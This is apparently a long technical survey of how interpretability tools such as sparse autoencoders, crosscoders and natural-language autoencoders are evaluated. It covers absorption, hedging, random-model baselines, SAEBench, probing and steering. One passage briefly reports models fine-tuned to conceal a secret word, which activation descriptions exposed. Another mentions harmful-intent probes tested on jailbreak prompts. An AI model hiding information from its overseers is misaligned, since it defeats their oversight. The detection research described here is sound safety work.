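Absorption differs from feature splitting, in which one broad latent becomes several narrower ones. In another dictionary, for example, one latent fired on words starting with a lowercase "l" and another on words starting with a capital "L". A researcher can find both and relabel them. With absorption, the exceptions are arbitrary and can't be predicted from the label.

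To measure absorption, Chanin and colleagues took these steps for each letter:

1. Find the main latents for the letter. They added latents to a small classifier and counted an extra one as part of the group if it raised F1, the combined measure of precision and recall, by more than 0.03.
2. Collect the tokens that a probe classifies correctly but on which none of the main latents fires.
3. Estimate the effect of deleting each of the other latents on the model's answer. Count an absorption if the most important one has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and an effect at least 1.0 larger than the next.
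4. Divide the number of absorptions by the number of tokens that the probe correctly assigned to the letter.

They found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Absorption was more common in larger dictionaries and at lower L0, and no setting eliminated it. They chose the thresholds in these steps by inspecting examples. They consider the resulting rates an underestimate because the method misses cases where several latents share the absorbed feature or the main latent fires weakly. The method also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, where the model has already moved the spelling information to another token.

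The "starts with S" latent had an F1 of 0.81. Since precision cannot exceed 100%, its recall was at least 68%, so it could have missed up to 32% of the words that start with S. Absorption may not account for all of those misses.

Explanation scores are poorly suited to finding cases where a latent fails to fire on the concept in its label. Suppose a latent labelled "US cities" fires on most of them but never on New York. In a detection test, every passage that activates the latent mentions a US city, so the label correctly predicts all of them. Randomly chosen passages that don't activate it rarely mention New York, so the label correctly predicts nearly all of those too. A researcher can find the gap by collecting many examples of the labelled concept from an independent source, checking how many activate the latent, and comparing the result with a probe trained on the same examples. This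 check matters most for a latent meant to flag deception or bias, where missing a case is the serious error.

### A label that leaves out part of the latent

Making the dictionary smaller reduces absorption, but Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging* that a dictionary with too few latents mixes correlated features, much as one with too low an L0 does. Each latent tends to pick up parts of features that have no latent of their own. They trained a dictionary with a single latent on two artificial features. The second feature could fire only together with the first, and did so 20% of the time. The latent mostly matched the first feature, but it was also about a quarter as similar to the second. When the features tended to exclude each other, the latent picked up a negative amount of the second.

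This mixing, which they call hedging, lowers the reconstruction error, and a stronger sparsity penalty did not help in either of these cases.

To look for hedging in real dictionaries, they added 64 latents to a trained dictionary, continued training, and measured how far the old latents moved along the new latents' directions compared with random directions. An old latent that had contained part of a feature should lose that part once the feature has its own latent. On Gemma-2-2B, the effect was much larger in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still present at 65,536.

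A hedged latent can easily pass a test on its strongest activations, because the main feature dominates there. Testing the whole range of activations is more likely to reveal the problem. Bricken and colleagues noted that a latent at a slight angle to the right feature can behave inconsistently when it fires weakly. Adding latents is a more direct test but requires more training.

### Latents that looked new and weren't

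Some labels describe where a latent came from rather than what it responds to. Researchers who want to know how fine-tuning changed a model can train a crosscoder, a dictionary for two models at once. Each latent has one firing strength but two directions, one for the base model and one for the fine-tuned chat model. If the base direction has almost no length, the concept would seem to be new in the chat model. The usual measure compares the two lengths:

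$$\Delta_{\text{norm}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d^{\text{chat}}\rVert - \lVert d^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max\big(\lVert d^{\text{chat}}\rVert, \lVert d^{\text{base}}\rVert\big)}\right)$$

A value of 0.5 means the directions are equally long. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) labelled latents "chat-only" at 0.9 or above, where the base direction is at most a fifth as long as the chat direction. In a crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B trained with a penalty on firing strengths, 3,176 latents met this cut-off and formed a clearly separate group in the histogram, but most of them were not specific to the chat model.

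The penalty produced these false positives in two ways. It increases with the length of both directions, so if a concept is weaker in the base model, training can shrink the base direction to zero even though the base model still represents the concept. Alternatively, other latents may represent the same concept in the base model, since the penalty is no higher when the two models use different latents for it.

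Minder and colleagues checked each latent by asking how much of its chat direction would best help reconstruct the base model's activations:

$$\beta^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \big\lVert \beta f(x_i)\, d^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x_i)\big\rVert_2^2$$

Here $f(x_i)$ is the latent's firing strength on text $x_i$ and $h^{\text{base}}(x_i)$ is the base model's activation. They divided this quantity by the same quantity for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models. Computing the ratio separately for the crosscoder's base reconstruction and for its error shows which of the two problems occurred.

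They then trained a BatchTopK crosscoder, which has no penalty on length, and found that the original measure worked. To test it, they added latents to the base model's activations, ran the result through the later layers of the chat model, and measured how closely the predictions matched the real chat model's. Of the 3,176 latents with the highest $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$, the top half closed 50% of the gap between the models over the first nine tokens measured, and the bottom half closed 6%. In the crosscoder with the penalty, the top half did no better than the bottom half.

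The same cut-off on the same formula was therefore informative for one training method and misleading for another. Explanation scores would have partly revealed the problem, because the worst-affected latents in the first crosscoder were also harder to label. But an accurately labelled latent can still represent a concept the base model already had. Checking this requires looking for the concept in the base model's activations, and even then Minder and colleagues could not tell a new concept from an old one that is active on different text after fine-tuning.

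### Describing a whole activation in words

A newer method describes the entire activation in ordinary sentences instead of using separate latents. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. The verbaliser describes an activation in a few short paragraphs, and the reconstructor uses those paragraphs to recreate the activation. Training rewards the verbaliser when the reconstruction is close to the original. The best versions explained 60% to 80% of the variance.

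As with dictionaries, this objective does not require the description to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude and then limited how far the verbaliser's style could drift, which kept the text readable. The text still contained inventions. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage did not mention, the Joseon Wangjo Sillok. Such an invention can help reconstruction, because the reconstructor can learn to associate the name with activations about Korean history.

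The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. There had been some hope that training would remove them, because deleting true claims from a description damaged reconstruction more than deleting false ones did. That difference was also too noisy to use for checking individual claims. Claims were more often right when they described a text's broad theme rather than specific details, and when they recurred across neighbouring tokens.

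Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) got worse results in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*. They split descriptions from four publicly released autoencoders into separate claims and had a language model compare each claim with the source text. Between 76% and 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted. When they trained their own autoencoders on three models, a combined index of unsupported claims and bad writing rose with variance explained (correlations of 0.78 to 0.96). Picking the checkpoint with the best reconstruction would therefore tend to yield one with more invented content.

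These percentages may overstate the problem, because a true statement about what the model was thinking could count as unsupported if the source text did not mention it. The descriptions were also informative enough that a second model, reading only a description, could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. Lek and colleagues conclude that reconstruction rewards useful clues whether or not they are true. They also cite Zhang and Turner, who found that autoencoders with different starting points reached similar reconstruction accuracy, but their descriptions differed in plausibility.

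Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue more generally that good reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to identify the activation, but the description can still be wrong about what the activation does.

Better training can reduce made-up claims. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added a reward for claims that a language model could verify against the text and a penalty for false ones. Using both for the last 50 rounds of training made claims substantially more accurate, but using them throughout made descriptions vague. They also tracked performance on several tasks with known answers, all of which improved during the first 100 rounds. After that, descriptions became less useful for identifying the period of a historical text or the technique behind a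 maths answer, even as reconstruction kept improving.

Researchers can catch invented details about the source text by checking the text, but to verify a claim about the model's beliefs, they need a case where they already know the answer. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used models that other researchers had fine-tuned to conceal a secret word. Descriptions of the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations revealed the word for most of these models.

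Interventions are the other option, but their results need careful interpretation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited a description to say that the model would be penalised, rather than rewarded, for even numbers. They converted the edit into a change in the activation, and the model gave more odd numbers. Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation affects the model's choice, but point out that the model would respond the same way whether the activation held a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards a particular answer.

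## Would a tool that learned nothing also pass?

The floor for an explanation score is what random guessing would get, and the floor for loss recovered is the result of zeroing the layer. Beating these floors is easy and doesn't show that a tool found anything the model learned. A harder comparison is a null baseline, which is the score of a version of the tool or the model that lacks the learned structure.

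The logic is that of a medical test. Suppose a latent either reflects learned structure or doesn't. Passing a cut-off changes the odds like this:

$$\frac{P(\text{learned}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{not learned}\mid\text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{learned})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{not learned})}\times\frac{P(\text{learned})}{P(\text{not learned})}$$

If 90% of latents with learned structure pass and 80% of those without it also pass, a latent that had a 50% chance of reflecting something learned before the test has a 53% chance after passing. If only 10% of the latents without learned structure pass, that chance rises to 90%. We can't tell which case we are in from the cut-off alone.

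Researchers can remove learned structure from the model or from the dictionary. To test whether a score depends on what the model learned, they can randomise the model's weights and train an ordinary dictionary on the result. To test whether the score depends on what the dictionary learned, they can keep the real model and hold parts of the dictionary at random values. Researchers had already randomised image classifiers to check attribution methods.

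### Dictionaries for random models

Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries within each weight matrix of their one-layer model, which kept the individual weights but destroyed their arrangement. They then trained a dictionary on the shuffled model and scored its latents automatically. The median explanation score was higher than for the real model.

The shuffled model had many latents that fired on a single token, such as "span", "file" or a full stop. Bricken and colleagues put a latent in this group if its strongest activation fell on the same token in all 20 of its top examples. The real model had fewer such latents, and their weak activations fell on other tokens more often. A label like "the word 'file'" is easy to write and predicts almost perfectly when a latent that fires only on that token will fire. Among the remaining latents, the real model's scored higher than the shuffled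 model's, which did about as well as ordinary neurons.

Human scoring favoured the real model, partly because the rubric also covered each latent's effect on the output. Bricken and colleagues also automated that part by asking a language model which next tokens a latent should promote, given its label. Median accuracy was 74% for the real model and 50%, which is chance, for the shuffled one. Training a dictionary uses only the activations, not the later weights that turn them into predictions. A match between a latent's label and its effect on the output must therefore come from the model and not just from patterns in the text.

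Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a much larger comparison on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK dictionaries with 32 active latents on five versions of each model:

- the ordinary trained model
- a model with every weight redrawn at random, using the mean and variance of the trained weights in the same matrix
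- the same, but with the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input
- the model as it was before training began
- a control, which was the trained model with a fresh random vector in place of each token's embedding every time the token occurred

The researchers sampled 100 latents from each dictionary and scored their labels by fuzzing. They reported the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the scoring model ranks a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one. For Pythia-6.9B, the curves for the trained and random models overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. Variance explained was also broadly similar for the trained and random models. Loss recovered was uninformative here because a random model predicts text very badly with or without a dictionary.

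The explanation score also varied little with dictionary quality. On Pythia-1B, Heap and colleagues trained very small dictionaries, with only twice as many latents as dimensions and four latents active per token. These reconstructed activations clearly worse than the standard ones, but their explanation scores were similar.

In the smallest models, random versions did score lower than trained ones. According to Heap and colleagues, this agrees with *Towards Monosemanticity*, in which Bricken and colleagues found that automated scores separated random models from trained ones. But that paper's appendix reports a higher median score for the shuffled model than for the trained one, so the results for small models conflict. This could be because the two groups scored labels differently or because they trained dictionaries on different parts of the model.

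### What the averages hide

Heap and colleagues expected random models to yield simpler latents, and measured this with the entropy of the tokens on which a latent fires. If $p_t$ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token $t$ in its top examples, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \ln p_t$$

A latent that fires on one token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on ten tokens has an entropy of 2.3. Entropy rose through the layers of the trained models but stayed lower in the random ones. One latent in a middle layer of an untrained Pythia-6.9B fired on the word "trainers" whether it meant tennis coaches, medical training devices or shoes.

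The control had the highest entropy and the worst labels, so high entropy alone isn't a sign of quality. Entropy and label scores are more informative together. In the random versions of Pythia-6.9B, the more tokens a latent fired on, the worse its label scored. The trained model also had latents that fired on many tokens and still matched their labels well. Averaging over 100 latents mixes these with the single-token ones and hides the difference.

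This is a good reply to anyone who concludes from the result that dictionaries find nothing in trained models, which Heap and colleagues explicitly don't claim. Their result does undermine a cut-off on the average explanation score, and the remedy is to compare latents of the same kind. When Bricken and colleagues set the single-token latents aside, the automated score favoured the real model.

### A random network still passes on its input

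Another reply is that a random network still has structure. Even with random embeddings, a token gets the same starting vector every time it appears. Later layers add to that vector without erasing it, so a dictionary can learn a latent for the token. The control removes this consistency, which probably explains why its labels failed.

Heap and colleagues show with a short derivation that random weights can preserve superposition. Suppose the input is a sum of sparse features, $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, where the columns of $D$ are the feature directions, $z$ holds their strengths and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives

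$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon$$

The linear step keeps the same sparse strengths $z$, along new directions $WD$. This argument covers only a linear step, so Heap and colleagues also passed artificial data and word vectors through small random networks with a nonlinear step. The outputs were often easier to reconstruct sparsely than the inputs. Even inputs without planted features produced fairly sparse outputs, so random networks may create some of this structure. Heap and colleagues leave open whether preserving sparse structure or creating it matters more in full-sized models.

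On this view, a dictionary for a random model may describe that model correctly, but it would be a mistake to conclude that training put the structure there. Whether this matters depends on how the dictionary is used. Someone who needs a detector for the word "file" can use a single-token latent wherever it came from, but someone who claims, based on a latent, that the model learned a concept of deception needs to show that the latent doesn't just track a few words.

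Text may also be an unusually easy case. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on chess by Karvonen and colleagues, in which dictionaries extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. Unlike a word, which is rare and has a meaning of its own, a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare or correspond to any one input token.

### Dictionaries with random parts

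Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model and randomised the dictionary instead. They built three baselines:

1. In the frozen decoder, every latent's direction stays at a random value, and training adjusts only the encoder and the biases.
2. In the soft-frozen decoder, the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.
3. In the frozen encoder, the directions that decide when latents fire stay random, and training adjusts only the firing thresholds and the decoder.

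The idea for the soft-frozen version came from watching an ordinary dictionary train. After 5% of the training steps, the dictionary already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its directions had barely moved.

They trained these baselines and ordinary dictionaries on 500 million tokens, using two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B. The table gives results for BatchTopK dictionaries with an L0 of 160 on the middle layer of Gemma. The explanation score is detection accuracy, and sparse probing here uses only the best latent for each labelled concept. Causal editing is the SAEBench test that tries to make the model place Paris in Japan.

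| Dictionary | Variance explained | Explanation score | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.87 to 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | not stated | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | about 30% of latents above 0.7 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues say in their summary that the baselines match trained dictionaries, scoring 0.87 against the trained dictionaries' 0.90 for explanation, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. Each baseline score comes from the best baseline for that metric, and no single frozen dictionary did as well as the trained one on every metric.

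A rule that combined the metrics, requiring 0.8 for variance explained and 0.7 for both probing and causal editing, would accept the trained dictionary in the table and reject all three baselines. But we chose those thresholds after seeing the scores, and the same rule would reject the fully trained dictionaries on the later Gemma layer and on Llama, which scored only 0.51 and 0.53 on causal editing.

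The editing test averages how often an edit changes the intended fact and how often it leaves other facts alone, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. The frozen dictionaries scored between 0.48 and 0.52 at these two sites. The baselines come close to the trained dictionaries there, apparently because none of the edits worked well.

The claim that the baselines "match" the trained dictionary also needs qualifying. Korznikov and colleagues trained each dictionary from three random seeds and ran 30 statistical comparisons for each of three metrics. The trained dictionary was significantly better in all 30 for variance explained, 21 for probing and 20 for editing. Some of these comparisons involved weaker versions of the baselines that they left out of the main results. But with only three seeds, a real difference can easily fail to reach significance.

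### How much the frozen dictionaries could still learn

None of the three baselines learned nothing. Each has at least one part that training could adjust, and this affects what its score shows.

The soft-frozen decoder has the most freedom. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any given feature lying within a cosine of 0.8 of one of the 73,728 random starting directions is below $10^{-315}$, and conclude that this baseline can align with the model's features only by chance. That is right for close matches, but the constraint still allows partial alignment well above chance. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its start can have a component of $\sqrt{1-0.8^2} = 0.6$ in almost any other direction. Each latent can therefore reach a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any feature, while two random directions in this space typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

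When Korznikov and colleagues made the test stricter by raising the limit to 0.95, variance explained fell from 0.79 to 0.69, but probing fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and editing from 0.73 to 0.68. By the same geometry, a latent could still reach a cosine of about 0.31 with a chosen feature. The ablation therefore shows that the downstream scores don't depend on precise directions, but not that they would stay as high without any learned directions.

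Freezing the decoder removes learned directions, but the encoder can still learn when each latent should fire. Sparse probing depends only on when latents fire, so this baseline does well on it, as expected. A fairer null for probing is the frozen random encoder, which scored 0.64. Guessing scores 0.50 and the trained dictionary 0.72, so the frozen encoder achieved more than 60% of the trained dictionary's advantage over guessing. Korznikov and colleagues attribute such results to the size of the dictionary. Among tens of thousands of random directions, some will correlate with almost any given concept, and the test picks the best one.

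Explanation scores also depend on when latents fire. The frozen encoder did clearly worse on these scores, with only about 30% of its latents above 0.7. The close result of 0.87 against 0.90 comes from a baseline whose encoder was fully trained. So explanation scores can distinguish a trained encoder from a random one, although Heap and colleagues found that they often can't distinguish a trained model from a random one.

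Korznikov and colleagues address the objection that testing latents one at a time is unfair because dictionaries may represent concepts through groups of latents. They reply that people label and steer latents individually, so the usual applications need each latent to mean something. They also repeated the probing test with the five best latents instead of one, and the best baselines came within 3% to 8% of the trained dictionaries. On the middle Gemma layer, the gap was wider than with one latent, which gives the objection some support.

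Korznikov and colleagues have also narrowed their conclusion. In February 2026, they wrote that dictionaries in their current state "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". The version they presented at the ICML machine learning conference claims only that current metrics can't certify meaningful features, and the revised paper describes the work as "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". The narrower claim fits the evidence better, because a trained dictionary may still be good even if the metric it passes is weak enough for a half-random dictionary to pass too.

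### From one comparison to a hypothesis test

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should routinely make such comparisons and treat them as formal hypothesis tests. The title refers to a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found parts of its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. With 10,000 regions and a 5% false-positive rate, about 500 would pass by chance.

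The paper proposes a simple procedure. A researcher applies the same tool to the real model and to $B$ randomised models, and records a score $T$ for each. The p-value is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{\,b : T_b \ge T_{\text{real}}\,\}}{B+1}$$

where the numerator counts the random models that score at least as well as the real one, plus one. The smallest possible value is $1/(B+1)$. A single random model can never give a p-value below 0.5, and three can't get below 0.25. At least 19 are needed to reach 0.05.

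The paper tried this on probes, with 100 randomised models for each test. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did much better than guessing at every layer of BERT, an early language model. But the test could not distinguish them at any layer from probes on randomly initialised copies of BERT. Much of a review's sentiment is evident from its words, and a random network preserves information about those words.

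Some results pass the test. In Pythia-160M, a probe could predict a place's latitude and longitude from its name. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation. With random layers above the embeddings, that fell to about 38% by the last layer. The trained model's final layers did significantly better than the random ones, so they had added or preserved geographical structure that random layers would not.

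The choice of null determines what such a result means. Randomising everything tests whether training mattered at all. Keeping the trained embeddings, as in the geography test, shows what the later layers contribute. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests randomising a single block of layers, shuffling the labels or using a partly trained model, and recommends that researchers report which null they used.

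A difference can be statistically significant but small. The soft-frozen decoder explained 79% of the variance against 85%, and this gap was highly significant because the scores varied so little between seeds. Whether six percentage points matter depends on what the dictionary is for, so a useful report gives the size of the gap along with the p-value.

A more practical objection is that running nulls takes too much computing time. The paper's answer is that many nulls need only a single run of the model, which is true for probes. Dictionaries take longer to test, because each random model needs its own dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one high-end GPU to train each dictionary, so 19 nulls would take more than nine days of GPU time for one layer of a small model. For a commercial model, it may only be feasible to run a few nulls and state the gap honestly.

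The paper calls beating a random network "a low bar". It sees the deeper problem as non-identifiability, where several incompatible explanations fit the same evidence equally well. For example, two dictionaries trained from different seeds could both beat every random baseline yet divide up the activations differently. The paper exempts exploratory work, which is meant to suggest hypotheses. A researcher can browse latents for ideas without a null, but needs one before using the latents' scores as evidence of what the model learned.

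## Does the dictionary do useful work, and can the tests tell?

Beating a random baseline shows that a dictionary has learned something, but its users also need to know whether it helps with a task. Functional tests are meant to measure this.

### How the tests work

**Sparse probing** requires labeled texts, such as reviews marked positive or negative. Karvonen and colleagues average each latent's activation over each text and pick the $k$ latents whose averages differ most between the two labels. They then train a small classifier on those latents alone and measure its accuracy on new texts. If the dictionary has a single latent for the concept, accuracy should already be high at $k = 1$.

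**RAVEL** tests whether editing a dictionary's latents can change one fact the model gives about an entity, for example making it place Paris in Japan. The researcher encodes the tokens "Paris" and "Tokyo" with the dictionary, copies the values of selected latents from Tokyo to Paris, and lets the model complete sentences about Paris. A short training run chooses which latents to copy. The score has two parts, cause (the intended fact changes) and isolation (other facts stay the same).

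**Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** starts with a biased classifier. The researcher trains it to tell professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses, so it can succeed by detecting gender. They then set the latents most closely tied to gender to zero and test the classifier on a balanced set of people:

$$S_{\text{SCR}} = \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{unbiased}} - A_{\text{before}}}$$

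Here $A_{\text{before}}$ and $A_{\text{after}}$ are the biased classifier's accuracy before and after the removal, and $A_{\text{unbiased}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the intended distinction. If removing the latents raises accuracy from 60% to 75%, and the unbiased classifier reaches 90%, the score is 0.5.

**Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** extends this idea to several classes, such as dentists, architects and accountants, with one probe for each. Let $D_{ij}$ be the accuracy that the probe for class $j$ loses when the researcher zeroes the latents most important for class $i$. Then

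$$S_{\text{TPP}} = \operatorname{mean}_{i=j} D_{ij} - \operatorname{mean}_{i \neq j} D_{ij}$$

A high score means that removing the "dentist" latents damages the dentist probe but not the others. For both SCR and TPP, the researcher must choose how many latents to remove, usually between 2 and 500.

To test **unlearning**, the researcher finds latents that fire often on texts about dangerous biology and rarely on ordinary encyclopedia articles, then sets each one to a negative value whenever it fires. The model should then get questions about dangerous biology wrong but still correctly answer more than 99% of the unrelated questions it got right before.

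For **steering**, the researcher strengthens a latent while the model writes, then judges whether the text expresses the latent's concept, stays coherent and still follows the user's request.

### Better reconstruction, worse separation

Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench to test whether better reconstruction makes dictionaries more useful. They trained more than 200 dictionaries of seven designs on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, with about 4,000 to 65,000 latents and L0 values from 20 to 1,000. They scored the dictionaries on eight metrics: five functional tests (all those above except steering), loss recovered, an explanation score, and a measure of absorption, in which a latent fails to fire on some cases of its own concept.

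The metrics conflict most clearly on Matryoshka dictionaries. On Gemma-2-2B, at L0 values between 40 and 200, these dictionaries did best on absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR and TPP, but they recovered less of the loss than TopK and BatchTopK dictionaries. A researcher choosing by loss recovered would therefore have rejected the design that separated concepts best.

Increasing the number of latents generally improved loss recovered and explanation scores for every design. For most designs, it also worsened absorption and SCR. Matryoshka dictionaries were the exception, with SCR generally improving and absorption worsening only slightly. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that larger dictionaries break broad concepts into narrow latents, while Matryoshka's nested training preserves some of the broad ones.

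Above an L0 of 200, Matryoshka dictionaries were often no better than the others, and their lead on SCR did not appear on Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise because the metrics peaked at different values. They decline to combine the metrics into one score because any weighting would be arbitrary.

A dictionary that ranks first on SAEBench may still be the wrong tool, because the rankings mostly compare dictionaries with one another. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that simpler methods outperform dictionaries on several of the tasks.

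### Dictionaries against ordinary probes

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether dictionaries improve on ordinary probes. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification datasets, with questions such as whether a headline made the front page or whether one sentence follows from another. They used activations from Gemma-2-9B and repeated the main experiments on Llama-3.1-8B.

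They imitated a practitioner choosing from a set of tools:

1. For each dataset, train five ordinary kinds of classifier on the activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network.
2. Pick the one that does best on validation data, and record its score on separate test data.
3. Repeat the choice with dictionary-based probes added to the options.

If dictionary probes were useful, the average test score would rise. With plenty of balanced training data, the procedure picked a dictionary probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly.

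Kantamneni and colleagues expected dictionaries to do better in difficult conditions, where a small set of meaningful latents might stop a classifier from learning accidental patterns. They varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024 and the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. Adding dictionary probes did not meaningfully improve average performance at any setting. They also tested mislabelled training data and test texts that differed from the training texts. Validation data is a poor guide in those cases, so they compared one dictionary probe directly with logistic regression, and the dictionary probe did worse on average.

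One of their examples shows how a latent can fail on new data because it is narrower than the concept it is supposed to detect. A latent for mentions of living rooms separated English sentences almost perfectly, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.99. On French translations of the test sentences, this fell to 0.64 because the latent did not fire on the French phrase.

An earlier report from Anthropic had found a slight advantage for dictionary probes. Kantamneni and colleagues could not check its dataset, but they showed how a weak baseline can create such an advantage:

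| What the dictionary probe uses | What the ordinary probe uses | Datasets on which the dictionary probe wins |
|---|---|---|
| The last token | The last token | 2.2% |
| Each latent's strongest firing anywhere in the text | The last token | 19.6% |
| Whichever of these two does better in validation | The last token, or a learned weighting of all tokens | 8.7% |

In the middle row, only the dictionary probe has access to the whole text. Giving the ordinary probe the same access removed more than half of the dictionary's wins. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, a post about the project, two of the researchers write that promising results for dictionaries repeatedly disappeared once they looked hard for a strong baseline.

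Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported similar results in 2025 on a task closer to practical safety work, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, including unfamiliar jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to comply with harmful requests). They also added harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as requests to put a dangerous-sounding text in capitals.

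Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar prompts. A probe using a single latent could not fit the training data. Probes using about 20 latents fit it and worked on similar new prompts, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probes on unfamiliar ones. Training the dictionary further on chat data closed only about half of this gap.

Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the dictionary's reconstructions, which avoids having to choose latents. This probe also did significantly worse on unfamiliar prompts than a probe trained on the original activations. The dictionary had apparently discarded some of the information needed to recognise harmful intent, so choosing better latents would not fully solve the problem.

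After this project and other negative results, the team made fundamental research on dictionaries a lower priority. The two studies are not fully independent, since Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both, and the studies relied mainly on the same family of dictionaries for Gemma 2. But the Llama experiments and the range of datasets make it unlikely that one bad dictionary explains the results.

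Both studies give good reason to use an ordinary probe when labelled examples are available. They are weaker evidence about whether latents match the model's features, because a probe is trained on labels for the concept it has to detect and a dictionary is trained without them. Kantamneni and colleagues concede that even a dictionary of the model's true features might offer only a mild advantage over a probe.

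### Steering depends on which latents researchers pick

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting concepts and steering a model towards them. It tested two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts came from the published labels of the dictionaries' own latents, so each dictionary supposedly had a latent for every concept in its test.

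For steering, a language model rated each text from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero. Detection scores are areas under the ROC curve, where random guessing scores 0.5.

| Method | Detection | Steering (0 to 2) |
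|---|---|---|
| Prompting a model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not applicable |

Difference in means beat the dictionaries at both tasks, even though it is one of the simplest steering methods. The researcher averages the activations on texts with the concept, subtracts the average on texts without it, and adds the resulting direction to the model's activations.

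Much of the dictionaries' poor detection came from the labels. When Wu and colleagues chose the latent using 144 labelled examples instead of its label, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917. They accept that the labels partly explain the dictionaries' results. But a word-counting method scored 0.914, so the detection task may not require much understanding of the concept. One possible reason is that GPT-4o mini wrote the texts containing the concept, while Gemma wrote most of those without it, so a classifier could partly learn to recognise which model wrote a text. Wu and colleagues reduced this problem by adding to the test set some difficult negative examples that GPT-4o mini also wrote.

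The table also shows that a team can't rely on a detection score to tell how well a method will steer a model. The linear probe was among the best detectors but among the worst at steering, and choosing latents that detected better did not improve steering.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replied in *Steering LLMs?* that the comparison had been unfair to dictionaries. They labelled latents using posts from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". For every latent and tag, they checked how well the latent's firing predicted the tag. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with little estimated effect on the model's output, and kept the 50 best pairs. On several of the site's forums, these latents steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as the LoRA baseline in AxBench, but not as well as prompting.

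Dropping the requirement that a latent affect the output changed the results only modestly. The latents that Jørgensen and Hansen chose based on which texts activate them therefore usually had the matching effect on the model's output, which is encouraging for anyone who relies on labels.

Still, they kept the 50 best matches they found, while Wu and colleagues sampled 500 concepts without checking that a good latent existed. Prompting also scored higher on the Stack Exchange tags, which suggests that these concepts were easier. The reply shows that dictionaries contain some latents that steer well, but someone who needs to steer towards a particular concept can't assume that the dictionary has a good latent for it.

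### Looking for concepts nobody has labelled

In all these comparisons, the researchers knew in advance which concept they wanted. Dictionaries may be more useful when nobody knows what to look for, because a probe needs labelled examples of a concept that someone has already thought of.

Smith and colleagues, for example, took their harmful and harmless training prompts from different collections, and the latents that best separated the two sets revealed irrelevant formatting differences, such as whether a prompt ended in brackets. The team removed these differences before training its final probes. That probably helped the ordinary probes too, which might otherwise have learned to detect the brackets.

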